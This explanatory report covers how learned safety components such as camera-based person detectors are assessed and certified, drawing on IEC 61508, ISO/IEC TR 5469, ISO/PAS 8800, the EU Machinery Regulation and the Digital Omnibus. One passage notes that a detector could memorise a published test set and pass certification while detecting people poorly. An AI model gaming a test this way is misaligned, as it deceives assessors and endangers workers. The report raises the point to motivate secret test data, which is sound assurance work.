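# How reusable AI components are assessed and certified for critical industrial systems

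## What a certified AI component is and why reusing one is difficult

An AI component is a part of a larger system. Its behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, and it includes the software that runs it. Makers of machines, vehicles and industrial plants want to buy such components ready-made, with a certificate from an independent assessor, and build the same one into many products. The company that builds a component into a product is called the integrator, and it is responsible for the result. The certificate helps the integrator only to the extent that the supplier's evidence from one setting is still valid in another.

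A supplier might train a camera-based detector once to stop a robot arm when a person comes near, then sell it to a few hundred factories, each with its own lighting, workwear and floor traffic. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a detector of this kind in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. It has to tell people from the driverless vehicles that carry goods past the arm, so that the arm stops for a person but keeps working when a vehicle passes.

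Comparable products are on the market. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a functional safety certificate for an AI camera that stops machines, and called it the world's first of its kind. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník credits the certificate to TÜV, a name used by several German inspection companies. Invanta's announcement doesn't give an error rate or list the conditions under which the certificate holds. Other detectors work in factories without a certificate. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a neural network that watches two zones around a robot cell. It stops the robot if something fills more than 0.1% of the inner zone, and slows it to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone is occupied. The developers ran it in a real factory but still call it a research prototype, because certification would require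 much more rigorous validation.

### Functional safety and its grades

Unlike a fence around a robot, which protects people by being there, the detector protects them only if it works. Protection of this kind falls under functional safety, which IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical technology, defines as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. "Stop the arm when a person enters the zone" is a safety function. A hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and a risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it.

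Engineers grade that dependability in safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function cuts a risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and each higher level multiplies that range by ten. In IEC's example, a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe. Machine builders also use performance levels (PL), which run from a to e, with e the most demanding.

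A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the control logic to the brake, so strictly speaking a camera has no SIL of its own. Assessors instead describe a part as "SIL 2 capable", meaning designers may use it in safety functions up to SIL 2.

The supplier must also state the conditions in which the detector should work, including lighting, dust, background and the people themselves. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). One entry in the ODD of Kurzidem and colleagues sets human walking speed at 1,600 mm per second and arm and leg speed at 2,000 mm per second, so a running worker is outside the ODD.

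### Certificates, declarations, test reports and labels

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) sorts the resulting statements by who makes them. It calls a supplier's statement that its own product meets the requirements a declaration, and uses "certification" only when the statement comes from a body independent of both supplier and user. "Self-certification" is therefore an awkward term. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, use it for assessing their own emotion-recognition software against a published list of criteria. In ISO's vocabulary this is a first-party activity, however thorough the assessment.

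In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent and impartial. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* reports that exida, a certifier accredited by ANSI, the American standards institute, certified a sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair. ANSI's accreditation concerns exida's competence and does not add another test of the sensor.

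Testing determines some characteristic of a product. Certification also requires someone to review the results and decide whether they show that the product meets the requirements. For example, a laboratory could report that the detector found 9,990 of 10,000 people in a set of images without deciding whether that is good enough for a robot arm.

A CE marking gives a buyer little information about how a component was assessed. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the European route, in which the CE marking follows the EU declaration of conformity. For certain safety components, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by an EU state, must assess the product first. The letters "CE" look the same in either case, and a buyer cannot tell from them which conditions the assessor had in mind.

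exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for the Sonair device, an ultrasonic sensor that detects people near machines, covers one hardware version and one software version. It rates the device as SIL 2 capable and PL d, and makes the safety manual a mandatory part of the certification. It does not mention machine learning. A certificate like this is a statement of conformity, which ISO notes does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

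### The maker, the component and the finished system

Buyers also need to check what the assessor examined. The certificate that exida (2022) issued to the German manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs covers one product group's functional safety management system, which is how the group organises its safety work, while the Sonair certificate covers a device. A hurried buyer could confuse the two because both include a rating for "systematic capability".

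For AI, the best-known certificate of the organisational kind is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO (2025) has since published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit such management systems. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the British certifier as the first that the accreditation body UKAS accredited for this work. These audits assess the organisation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* likewise says that the standard mainly covers organisational practices, while the EU's AI Act targets individual systems. Autischer and colleagues add that the standard is not a technical specification for an AI system, so certification to it does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

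The supplier of the detector could thus have clear responsibilities, a tidy risk register and regular reviews, and still sell a network that fails to detect people who are kneeling. An audit of the management system would show that the supplier has a procedure for testing the network, but finding out whether the network detects kneeling people requires tests on the network itself. The organisational certificate does have the advantage of applying to the supplier whichever factory buys the product, because it contains so little about the product.

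*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, treats evidence about learned parts as component-level evidence and holds that conformity with safety standards requires assessing the integrated system under its operating conditions. For example, suppose the detector reacts in 0.1 seconds, after which one robot arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a heavier one takes a second. A person walking at 1.6 m per second covers about 0.6 m before the first arm stops and almost 1.8 m before the second does. The same detector with the same one-metre zone therefore protects people from the first arm but not the heavier one.

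Stopping some machines can be dangerous, as when a humanoid robot loses power while walking and falls over, possibly onto the person it should protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that safety methods for light curtains and drives are mature, but that no dedicated harmonised standard governs how a balancing two-legged robot reacts to a stop command, a gap that certified parts do not fill.

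### Safety, security and trustworthiness

Safety concerns harm from error or failure, and security concerns harm from an attacker. If the detector misses a worker because of glare, that is a safety problem. If somebody tampers with its software, or wears a pattern designed to hide people from it, that is a security problem, though the worker's injuries may be the same. Attackers can fool learned components. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that stickers have fooled vision systems in the real world, and that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on a standard benchmark of deliberately manipulated images.

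PSA Certified's *Security Assurance Certificate* (2026) covers a sensor that controls access to buildings and, like the Sonair certificate, lists fixed hardware and software versions. It certifies security, so it is not evidence of how often the sensor overlooks a person.

Trustworthiness is a broader term that covers both. The assessment catalogue that Autischer and colleagues used, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Some of these affect the robot arm's safety indirectly. For example, a detector that misses people in wheelchairs more often than others is unfair, and also unsafe for them. But a good result for transparency or data protection doesn't show that the arm will stop.

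### Why ordinary parts carry over

IEC describes a large market for generic parts that conform to IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, and that manufacturers use across industries. This market works because of how ordinary parts fail.

Some failures are random. Nobody can predict when a particular relay or chip will wear out, but over many devices such failures follow a probability distribution. The Sonair certificate lists 2,951 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours of operation, of which the device's own diagnostics detect 2,801. That leaves 150 undetected, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. An integrator can use this rate in its own calculation for the whole safety function, as exida requires, along with the failure rates of the other parts, the architecture and the repair time. The rate applies at any site where temperature, vibration and similar conditions stay within the stated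 limits.

Other failures are systematic. They have a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification or a software bug, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do, until somebody changes the design or the procedures. A duplicate device does not help much, since it contains the same mistake. Systematic failures also cause more of the problems. IEC cites a British study of 34 control system incidents, in which the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases and in design and implementation in another 15%.

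*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) states the classical position that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, so standards use the SIL to set the rigour of the development process instead. The developer works from a specification, traces each requirement to a piece of hardware or code, and checks that the two match. Once the developer removes a bug, it is gone from every copy in every factory, and the evidence of its removal accompanies the part.

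Even ordinary parts can be reused only within limits. The manufacturer SICK needed a separate assessment to sell a person-detecting laser scanner for use in fog, rain and snow, according to TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use*. Suppliers who develop a part before they know the system around it must write down assumptions that the integrator has to respect. Intertek (2026) warns that if the integrator violates them, the part's safety argument no longer holds. But engineers can identify which physical influences matter for a laser scanner and measure each of them.

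### What training on data changes

A learned component has no complete specification to check against. Kurzidem and colleagues call this a paradox of machine learning, because the method is most useful where nobody can write an exact rule, such as one that defines a human being in pixels. Training images take the place of the rule, and the National Academies point out that they will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs outside the training examples, safety depends on the hope that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Locherer and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the lack of a specification that ties definite inputs to definite outputs. This gap prevents the usual tracing of requirements. Kurzidem and colleagues found it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for their network from the top-level demand that the arm should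 not hit anyone, and they recommend approaching those requirements through repeated rounds of testing and improvement.

The component's behaviour also depends on input conditions in ways that can surprise its makers. According to the National Academies, learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones, so the error rate rises where the rare cases become common. This happens, for example, when a hospital uses medical imaging software trained at a university hospital with a different mix of patients.

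An example from cars is closer to the robot arm. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards a mannequin that crossed the road in the dark. The Subaru hit it in 2% of trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. When the mannequin wore reflective strips, which make a person easier for human drivers to see, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the sensors or the detection algorithms caused the failures, so the result does not prove that machine learning was at fault. But it shows that a change of clothing can defeat a detector that works tolerably in other conditions.

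Newer systems do better on average. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reports that the systems it tested avoided 60% of night-time collisions, compared with none in 2019. But high-visibility clothing, which many factories require, was still a problem. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in the same tests, the effect of this clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

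Engineers disagree about whether errors like these are systematic or random. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) interprets IEC 61508 as classifying all faults of a learned system as systematic, because the standard treats software faults that way, but concedes that the standard did not say so explicitly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software as if it failed at random hides the design problems that cause the failures. By contrast, *VEDLIoT* (2022), from a project on deep learning in connected devices, holds that because deep learning is probabilistic, software can no longer be assumed to have only systematic faults. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also finds random errors in learned models. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes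 that, in practice, the AI should be assigned a failure probability and a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures, with errors weighted by their importance.

For a component whose training is finished, the first camp has the better of the argument about causes. A fixed network normally gives the same output for the same image. If it misses a worker in a certain vest, pose and light, it will miss the next one too, and a second copy beside it will probably do the same. Only a change of design, such as retraining, removes the error. The second camp is right that errors still occur with some frequency, but the chance comes largely from the factory: who walks past, in what clothes, at what hour. If p(c) is the share of encounters that happen under condition c, and m(c) is the detector's miss rate under that condition, then

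overall miss rate = Σ p(c) × m(c), summed over all conditions.

Suppose the detector misses 1 in 10,000 people in plain clothes and 1 in 100 people in reflective vests. In a factory where 1% of the people near the arm wear vests, it misses about 2 in 10,000 people. In a factory where 80% wear them, the same software misses about 80 in 10,000.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) separates errors caused by the trained model's own insufficiencies from faults in the hardware and software that run it, and leaves those faults to existing standards. The supplier of the detector can therefore pass on a failure rate for the camera and the processor, much as Sonair does for its sensor. The supplier can't do the same for the network's miss rate, because that depends on both the network and where it is used, and the supplier knows only the network.

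## When the law requires independent assessment

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. From then on, the makers of some learned components must go through a notified body first. They can no longer decide for themselves that a component is safe enough to sell, as a supplier might do now even if it cannot state its detector's miss rate for every factory.

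The regulation covers whole machines and products sold to machine builders, including safety components, which can now be software. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), a program that performs a safety function is a safety component if its maker puts it on the market separately. The person detector therefore falls under the regulation whether the supplier sells a camera with the neural network built in or a file to install on someone else's camera.

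### Which components need a notified body

Annex I of the regulation lists higher-risk products in two parts. A notified body must always take part in assessing the conformity of Part A products. For Part B products, the manufacturer may declare conformity without one if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal as a way to comply with a particular law.

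Part A has only six entries. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists learned components alongside vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* from IBF Solutions, a firm that sells software for CE marking, reproduces the two entries on machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in, but only in respect of that system and only if it has not been placed on the market separately.

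This wording allows manufacturers to reuse an assessed component. If the maker of a robot arm trains its own detector, point 6 applies, and a notified body has to assess the detector as part of the arm. If the maker buys a detector that the supplier has already had assessed under point 5, the detector does not bring the arm under point 6, so one assessment of the component can serve hundreds of machine models.

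The integrator is still responsible for the machine. Under the recitals of the EU legislation, conformity assessment is solely the manufacturer's obligation, and the manufacturer's risk assessment is expected to cover interactions between components. For example, a builder that puts a certified detector on a heavier arm that stops more slowly must determine for itself that a one-metre zone is too small.

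The recitals also cover reusing evidence after a change. Anyone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee must carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates a new or increased risk that calls for significant new protective measures. In an assembly of several machines, however, they need not repeat tests on machines the change does not affect. It is usually easy to tell whether a change affects a steel guard, but harder with a learned detector, because a new conveyor that sends different people past the camera could raise the miss rate without anyone touching the detector.

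### The three procedures

The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose between three procedures, which EU law builds from standard "modules". Locherer and colleagues describe them.

Type examination (module B) suits a detector made in series. The supplier gives the notified body a specimen and the technical documentation, and the notified body examines whether the design meets the requirements. Under internal production control (module C), which follows, the supplier itself declares that its production process keeps every later unit in line with the approved type. This is easy for a trained network, since each copy of the file is identical. The weakness of the procedure is that the notified body examines the specimen outside the few hundred factories where the copies will run.

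Under full quality assurance (module H), the notified body assesses the quality management system the manufacturer uses to ensure that its products comply. This could suit a supplier with many variants of one detector. Because the assessment mainly covers the organisation, a buyer should also ask for test results for the version it is buying.

In unit verification (module G), a notified body examines an individual product. This suits a custom-built press line with its own learned safety function, because the body can inspect the actual installation. The result covers only that installation.

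The manufacturer must compile technical documentation whichever procedure it chooses. According to Locherer and colleagues, the file includes the risk assessment methods, the protective measures and the test results. For safety controls that depend on data, it must also describe the system's capabilities and limitations.

According to the European Commission's minutes, type-examination certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. Where the new regulation adds requirements, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, only protection against tampering, or both. So a maker of safety cameras could keep its existing evidence for the requirements that have not changed.

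### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Suppliers normally train a network, fix its weights and then sell it. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, points 5 and 6 don't apply to most detectors on the market. Locherer and colleagues set out both this reading and the broader one, which includes networks with fixed weights, and call for the EU to settle which is correct.

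Intertek (2025) argues for the wide reading. It believes the law targets machine learning's adaptive nature and the resulting unpredictability, whenever the learning takes place, so a network frozen after training still counts. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* also includes frozen networks. Its working definition covers any software that uses machine learning and works from generalisations drawn from data, such as a safety camera that detects people around robots. Both organisations sell assessments, so the wide reading brings them business. But the institute's certification arm is also a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, so its definition has practical effect.

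The text gives decent support to the narrow reading. A frozen network does not evolve in any ordinary sense. If every trained network were "self-evolving", the legislators could have written only "using machine learning approaches". The recitals also mention machines that learn to perform new actions, and risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour.

The rule's purpose favours the wide reading, although the narrow one fits the wording better. Intertek points out that only a small share of deployed systems update themselves in operation, so under the narrow reading the entry on the high-risk list would cover hardly any products. The narrow reading would also exempt frozen networks, even though they lack a complete specification just as networks that keep learning do.

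Under the wide reading, the supplier of a frozen detector always needs a notified body, even after good standards for AI appear. Under the narrow reading, if the detector belongs to a Part B category, the supplier could declare conformity alone only by using harmonised standards that cover the learned part, and would need a notified body until such standards exist. A frozen component in neither part of the list would need no outside examination.

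Cautious suppliers will probably plan for the wide reading, because if they are wrong, they have only paid for an examination they did not need. A supplier that wrongly assumes the narrow reading has sold a product without a compulsory examination, and its customers have built that product into their machines.

The Commission is late in preparing its guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as vibration and seat restraints. The editorial group had not yet fully agreed the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding, and when the expert group discussed seat belts in April, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text.

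Four industry associations had asked to postpone points 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after the guide settled their meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement, arguing, according to IBF Solutions, that independent assessment is crucial where AI performs a safety function. The associations dropped the request in their updated paper in March 2026 without giving a reason.

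### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was also going to apply to these components, alongside the Machinery Regulation. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Locherer and colleagues describe the combined procedure as it stood before July 2026. After the machinery procedure, the notified body would have applied the parts of the AI Act on access to the supplier's datasets and model, further evidence, and possible retraining if the system fell short. A single declaration of conformity would have covered both laws.

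The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this arrangement. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, but the final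 text moves only machinery.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them by a delegated act, which is a legal act it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states' Council. The delegated act must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The official text requires it to apply by 2 August 2028, although Cuatrecasas gives that date as the deadline for adoption. Since Parliament and Council normally have two months to object, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of June 2028. No draft seems to have been public by early December 2026.

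For perhaps a year and a half, notified bodies will have to examine learned safety components under the Machinery Regulation's existing health and safety requirements, without the AI-specific requirements that the EU considers necessary. A detector certified in 2027 may therefore have met different requirements from a similar one certified in 2029, so an integrator comparing them should check when each was certified.

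The planned act could also cover less than the old procedure, because the provisions it must reflect do not include the AI Act's rules on the notified body's access to datasets and models. In machinery cases, the notified body will no longer have a right to this access under the AI Act, but it can still make its certificate conditional on getting it.

For products that remain under the AI Act, the Omnibus postpones the high-risk requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include employment, education and the operation of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under a grace period, a supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without further certification until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a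 reason not to improve an old network. Whether learned machinery components get similar relief will depend on the delegated act.

The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, in aspects unrelated to safety, does not qualify, but a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A network that sorts parts by colour therefore no longer qualifies. The person detector still does, as does a network that plans the arm's path to save time, if a bad plan could swing the arm into a worker.

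This definition still affects machinery, because the AI Act still determines which machinery components are high-risk and so come under the delegated act. A component is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an independent assessment. The argument over "self-evolving" therefore also affects which components must meet the new AI requirements. A frozen component that needs no independent assessment under the Machinery Regulation would not be high-risk, so those requirements would not apply to it.

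### What the supplier owes the integrator

An integrator can seldom assess a purchased network without the supplier's help. Article 25 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI component in it to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. The agreement must enable the provider to meet its own obligations in full. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so an integrator that downloads an open detection network is not guaranteed this help.

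Under Article 25, a company also becomes the legal provider if it turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a visitor-counting camera to hold lift doors open. The original supplier must then hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Omnibus specifies these duties and makes breaches punishable by fines.

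The buyer of a person detector needs to be told about its known failure modes. But Article 25 has not applied to AI in machinery since July 2026, and the delegated act does not have to reflect it. A robot maker therefore has to negotiate for the supplier's cooperation, whereas a lift maker buying the same detector would have a legal claim to it. The robot maker should negotiate this before signing the purchase contract, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to reveal where its network fails.

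The AI Act's full high-risk regime still covers products under the eleven laws that remain in Section A. These products include lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, toys and medical devices. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) reports that negotiators also considered exempting toys and medical devices but decided against it. The Act does not automatically require a notified body for products in Section A. If a product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they keep that choice under the Omnibus, as long as they also apply harmonised standards or official common specifications for all the AI requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where these product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit some AI Act duties there, including those in Article 25.

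### Standards and assessors in short supply

When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of evidence. The manufacturer can cite a shared method whose adequacy others have already checked, instead of defending its own method in detail. For Part A components, the presumption does not replace the notified body's assessment, but it gives the supplier and assessor agreed criteria.

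Learned components do not yet have harmonised standards to be assessed against. By April 2026 the Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for use under the new regulation. It planned to cite them with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. In August EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation yet dealt with AI. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Those standards are also late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

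Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can prescribe how to document data, run tests and report uncertainty, but cannot set error limits that make sense in every sector. Those limits have to come from standards for particular uses. Even once the general standards are finished, therefore, a supplier could reuse the same test methods and much of the same documentation for factory robots and railways, but would still have to show in each case that the measured miss rate is low enough.

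Assessors may also be scarce. Locherer and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which Håkan Burden, Susanne Stenberg and Kristian Flink warned of a potential shortage of notified bodies for AI-based safety systems. The Danish Technological Institute calls itself one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine self-evolving safety components. Neither source gives a count, and the institute is advertising its own service, so the size of any shortage is uncertain. Delays would hurt small firms most, and about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

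To ease the bottleneck for products still under the AI Act, the Omnibus lets existing notified bodies that meet certain conditions assess high-risk AI for a transitional period. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also introduces codes that define what each body is competent to assess, including one for systems that process images and video. The list of product codes leaves out machinery, so the authorities that designate machinery bodies will have to judge those bodies' competence in AI under the Machinery Regulation.

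The bodies that do take on this work also need new test methods. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a conventional test in which a sensor has to detect a black cylinder. A learning algorithm could memorise a published set of test objects and pass even if it detects people poorly. They suggest that certification authorities could create their own representative datasets and keep them secret from the supplier until the examination.

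## Safety standards and the assurance argument

Until harmonised standards cover learned components, suppliers and assessors have to start from the functional safety standards they already use. The most general is IEC 61508, whose third part covers software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) states that engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware. As software spread, their attention shifted to mistakes in design and development, which IEC 61508 is meant to prevent by regulating how developers work.

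### What IEC 61508 requires of software

Developers first specify what the software must do, then divide the specification among modules and write the code. They test in the reverse order, checking the modules, then the assembled software, then the whole system against the matching level of the specification. Engineers draw this process as a V. Locherer and colleagues point out that the process depends on a clear relationship between inputs and outputs, because developers otherwise cannot link each requirement to a particular part of the system.

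If a robot must lose power within 20 milliseconds when someone breaks a light beam, an assessor can trace that requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test that exercises them and the test result. The assessor can also trace from code back to requirements. If a block of code serves no requirement, someone has to explain why it is there.

A detector that must recognise kneeling people has no separate group of weights for that task. The same weights also help it to recognise standing people, chairs and pallets, and ISO/IEC lists this "non-separability" among the main problems of verifying AI. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits how directly a requirement can be linked to the implementation. An assessor therefore can't isolate the weights for kneeling people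 and review them, and a supplier that retrains the network to recognise kneeling people better may also change how it handles everything else.

Code coverage, a common measure of test quality, also fails for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software record which parts of the code their tests have run, since a part that never ran could hide a bug. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can produce 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty factory floor would achieve this without testing how the network responds to people.

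The programs that fetch the image, run the network and send the stop signal are ordinary code that developers can specify and trace. Developers must also check that the network behaves the same on the small computer in the camera as on the large one where they trained it. The established standards give little help with the network itself, which classifies a shape as a person or not. ISO/IEC observes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

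### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that gives information and sets no requirements, so a certifier can use its ideas but can't certify conformity to it.

It covers three uses of AI. A learned component may carry out the safety function itself, as the person detector does. An ordinary safety function may protect people from equipment that AI controls, for instance when a fixed speed limiter restricts an arm whose path a network plans. Engineers may also use AI as a tool to design or develop a safety function. The second arrangement makes reuse easiest. If the limiter works whatever the network does, the integrator can replace the network without reassessing the safety evidence. A person detector can't benefit from this unless another device, such as a light curtain, can do its job.

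TR 5469 classifies each use of AI on two scales, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises. The usage level depends on the AI's task. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, developers use it as a tool. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it has no influence on that function. The technology class depends on how complex the problem is and how far existing standards can show that the technology is safe enough. In Class I, existing standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gap. In Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods.

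A formula fitted to a well-understood physical relationship could be in Class I, because engineers can compare it with the science. A deep network that recognises people is in Class II at best, and at usage level A. For such cases, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realisation principle. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages as acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it and generating outputs. The developer selects the properties that matter at each stage and derives acceptance criteria for them, which partly compensates for the missing link between requirement and code.

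The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements, but it is not finished. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In September, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

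### The ISO/PAS 8800 cycle, applied to stop signs

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which sets requirements for AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but do not perform well enough, such as a camera that can't see through fog. A neural network that overlooks a person usually has the second kind of problem. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would make every use of AI acceptably safe, because the uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast, so each project must build its own argument that its system is safe.

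*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies one round of the cycle to a stop-sign detector in a self-driving vehicle. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote it for BSI as an illustration.

A safety analysis of the vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then use the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and keep the reported position within 1.2 metres of the true one. Hawkins converts all three requirements into a target that developers can train and test against, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the network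 finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well the boxes it draws overlap the true ones. The network must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

Each conversion loses some information. A detector that succeeds in 95% of frames might miss every sign briefly or miss one sign in twenty completely, and only the second fault sends the vehicle straight through a junction. The combined score could also stay above 0.90 if the network found fewer signs but drew more accurate boxes. Hawkins warns that developers must understand how the three requirements contribute to the score and must justify the threshold. The 80-metre distance also depends on the vehicle's brakes and top speed, so a supplier selling the same network for a heavier vehicle could reuse the test images but would need a new pass mark.

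The next step is data. Hawkins sets five example requirements:

- the images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera;
- the signs must be ones found on UK roads;
- each labelled box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it;
- every type of sign must appear equally often;
- the images must cover each viable combination of conditions.

The roughly 52,000 available images show 43 types of sign and were taken on German roads with a different camera. Hawkins accepts the camera because it performs comparably and has the same resolution, and has the irrelevant German signs removed. This satisfies the requirement about signs, but the images still show German roads, where traffic drives on the right.

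Covering the conditions is harder. The ranges in Hawkins's list make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If 52,000 images were spread evenly over these combinations and 43 types of sign, there would be less than one image for each sign in each combination. Developers turn to synthetic images because of this shortage, although some combinations never occur. In this case, too few images showed heavy rain. The team added synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checked random samples of the AI's output. Part of the safety evidence therefore depends on how closely the generated rain resembles real rain.

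The team bases its design on a network that previously worked in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. This saves a great deal of training, but the truck's safety evidence does not carry over, because the team trains the network further and then tests the result from scratch. From the many candidates that meet the requirements, the team picks the one with the best balance between missed and false detections and logs its reasons.

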